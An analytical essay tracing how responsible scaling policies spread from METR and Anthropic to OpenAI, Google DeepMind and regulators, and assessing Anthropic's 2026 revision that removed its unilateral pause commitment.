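The idea of responsible scaling policies came from METR, an evaluation group then called ARC Evals. Anthropic credited the group and Paul Christiano, who was also one of Anthropic's trustees. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general guide published a week after Anthropic's policy, credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and Holden Karnofsky with help on the framing. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, wrote that he had spent much of his time in recent months helping to get such policies adopted. Anthropic was therefore both the first lab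 to adopt the idea and the one with the closest personal ties to the people promoting it.

### The policies that followed

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Published the RSP |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI | Described a planned policy for Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Published its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published its Frontier Safety Framework |
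| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Promised at the Seoul summit to publish such policies |
| February 2025 | Meta | Published its Frontier AI Framework |
| 2025 | California, New York and the European Union | Adopted rules requiring developers to publish such policies |

Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight.

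In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its second rating was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions and the board would be kept informed.

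Anthropic and OpenAI both made development conditional on measured danger. Anthropic classified a model by what it could do without its safeguards, because a thief could remove them cheaply, while OpenAI based its limits on how dangerous the model was with its safeguards working. A model that had dangerous knowledge but reliably refused to share it could therefore be medium risk at OpenAI and ASL-3 at Anthropic. OpenAI also promised extra security against theft, though, for models that were high risk before safeguards.

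### Evidence of influence

The order of events is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the others, because the companies were responding to some of the same outside influences. In July 2023 several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and OpenAI presented its framework as one way of keeping them. METR was also consulting several parties about its idea. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it listed among the dangers "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

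Governments were asking for such policies too. By late September, Britain's technology secretary had discussed responsible scaling in a speech that METR cited. In its reply to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it was heartened by the government's support for the idea and wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates OpenAI's submission for the British summit to 26 October, 37 days after the RSP. OpenAI could have written its plan in that time, but it had probably begun work on a new team and policy earlier. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, which suggests that the company timed the release for the summit.

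The companies' own statements are better evidence. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI recognised other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies". It linked to METR's guide rather than Anthropic's policy, but it almost certainly meant Anthropic, which was the first company to publish such a policy, according to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*.

In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring two kinds of internal report, one on what a model can do and one on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI adopted both six months later, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes in a footnote that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". This is the clearest known case of a rival adopting a specific practice and naming Anthropic as the precedent. A second footnote credits Meta with influencing how OpenAI chooses which risks to track.

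OpenAI's definition of a catastrophe also became closer to Anthropic's. In 2023 OpenAI defined it as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals". In 2025 it changed the second part to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, which is close to Anthropic's 2023 definition. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or the people who draft these documents may have settled on the same figures independently.

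Anthropic most likely influenced OpenAI, but more on the details of its safety policy than on the decision to have one. METR, the White House and the British government were all pressing for something similar, so OpenAI would probably have published a framework by the Seoul summit anyway.

### The 2026 revision

Anthropic had been loosening the policy for some time. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six and stopped treating early signs of self-copying as enough to require stronger protections. It also admitted small lapses that month, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it put the ASL-3 protections into effect that month.

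Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved most of the demanding measures to the industry list, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" that list on its own. In exchange, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks its models pose.

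Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The July 2026 version, version 3.4, describes when competitors' behaviour would still lead Anthropic to delay. It would do so in two situations, both involving a model able to replace its own researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress:

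- Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not necessarily promise to delay. It may also pause in other circumstances if it chooses. If it goes ahead with a risky model mainly because others are imposing similar risks, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve.

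Karnofsky, who had helped to devise responsible scaling policies in 2023, led the rewrite, which removed the policy's best-known feature. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took significant responsibility for the change and wrote that he had pushed for it since February 2025, the month after he joined Anthropic.

### Erosion or realism

On the unfavourable reading, competition weakened the promise just as it began to constrain Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required only a written safety argument. But Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders thought its models might well cross two higher thresholds within about two years. Anthropic could not meet the security requirements for those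 without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky also described an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not yet dangerous, because admitting otherwise could have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. He offered the pressure as a reason to remove the penalty, but it also shows how much business concerns had come to weigh on decisions the policy was supposed to protect from them.

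On the favourable reading, a lone pause would only let less careful companies take the lead, and admitting this was honest. METR's 2023 guide had recommended a clause for this case. It would let a developer continue scaling if others' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy contained only a narrower exception for extreme emergencies.

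Karnofsky also expects a long period in which nobody can show convincingly that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer argue that the biological risk was low, and nine months later, despite a large trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused during such a period would look deluded, and its rivals would raise money and recruit more easily. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity.

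This is a good argument against making such a promise, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it chose a stricter version. Karnofsky attributes this to design flaws, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise. He thinks the policy was always open to change and people were wrong to treat it as a promise to pause alone, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

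Anthropic did much to create the impression that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was binding. It told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP and that the commitment to pause was perhaps its most notable feature. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. One critic, replying to the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post, recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees called the RSP binding. Several had contrasted it with the vaguer assurances about not advancing the frontier and told the critic to hold Anthropic to the RSP instead.

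Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples anyone had offered. The critics have the stronger case about what Anthropic promised, but Karnofsky may still be right about whether keeping the promise would have reduced the risk.

### Whether rivals weakened their policies too

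Google and OpenAI also made their safety commitments depend on what other developers did, as Anthropic had done first. A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. In April OpenAI added a section on marginal risk, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

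At the same time, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and moved self-copying and long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research. But it kept a rule that if a model reached the highest level, critical, in any tracked area, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic therefore went further in abandoning an unconditional pause in February 2026 than OpenAI had in its 2025 framework.

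This sequence doesn't show that Anthropic led the others to add their exceptions. METR had recommended an exception of this kind in 2023, and all three companies faced the same competition. But if Anthropic takes credit for the frameworks its rivals adopted after the RSP, then by the same reasoning it bears some of the blame for the exceptions they added after its footnote.

Conditional promises can also keep standards high. If every company will take precautions as long as the others do, all of them may keep doing so, or one may stop and free the others to stop too. The outcome depends on how well the companies can observe one another, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms deciding when to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions for delay apply, so its remaining promises to pause are weaker than they look.

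### Whether voluntary policies helped or replaced regulation

When the first policies appeared, critics feared that governments would accept them instead of passing laws. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano argued that voluntary policies would help regulation by showing governments which precautions were practical, giving the public something specific to criticise, and making it easier to argue that serious danger calls for serious measures. He expected that a very good policy could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. He also thought a competent state would regulate at once, and said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he believed they made regulation harder.

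A commenter replied that the policies "support regulatory capture", meaning companies would persuade governments to adopt rules the companies had designed for themselves. Others worried that METR's guide presented the policies as a substitute for law. In October 2023, METR revised the guide to say that it did not intend them to replace law.

Christiano was partly right. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws require developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, the least burdensome practice in those policies. But Karnofsky himself says no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions.

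The critics' strongest point is that the safety community had alternatives. One critic recalled that in 2023 it could have asked governments to limit the computing power used to train models. Instead it mostly developed tests and conditional promises, and the critic estimated that about 60% of its talent and funding went into such plans. An early defender of the policies replied that the critic's view had aged better than his own. Karnofsky disagreed, because he had seen almost no political support for limiting the size of training runs and thought the campaign for an immediate pause had fared even worse.

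No one can know whether a campaign for limits would have succeeded, but it would have faced the same governments, which Anthropic described as turning towards competitiveness and growth. The policies probably helped produce the modest laws that exist. They may also have delayed a public argument for stricter ones, because people who believed the companies would pause when necessary had less reason to demand them.

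### What spread to other companies

Karnofsky used to expect a race to the top in which companies competed over the wording of their policies and the wording made them behave better. He now thinks a company with committed staff does something useful, and the others feel pressure to match whatever is visible. His main example is Anthropic's work on classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with biological or chemical weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick without something like the RSP, and Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar defences.

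That account fits the evidence better than the original one. Published frameworks, internal reports and weapons classifiers all spread, and a company can adopt any of them without falling behind. The pause was the part of the policy that could have made a company fall behind, and even Anthropic did not keep it in its original form. The RSP probably made rivals more careful in some ways, but there is no sign that it slowed any of them down, and the founders' critics worry about both how careful companies are and how fast they move.

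It is also unclear how much of this influence required a new frontier lab. METR had the idea but needed a company that built leading models to adopt it first. Anthropic did so a week before METR published its guide. Without Anthropic, METR would have had to persuade OpenAI or Google, where it had fewer friends, to go first. It might have succeeded some months later, with a vaguer policy.

Anthropic's remaining promise, to delay when it is clearly ahead, would be a harder test of its restraint because keeping it would mean giving up its lead. But OpenAI's best model ranked just behind Anthropic's in November 2026, so Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it is not clearly ahead.
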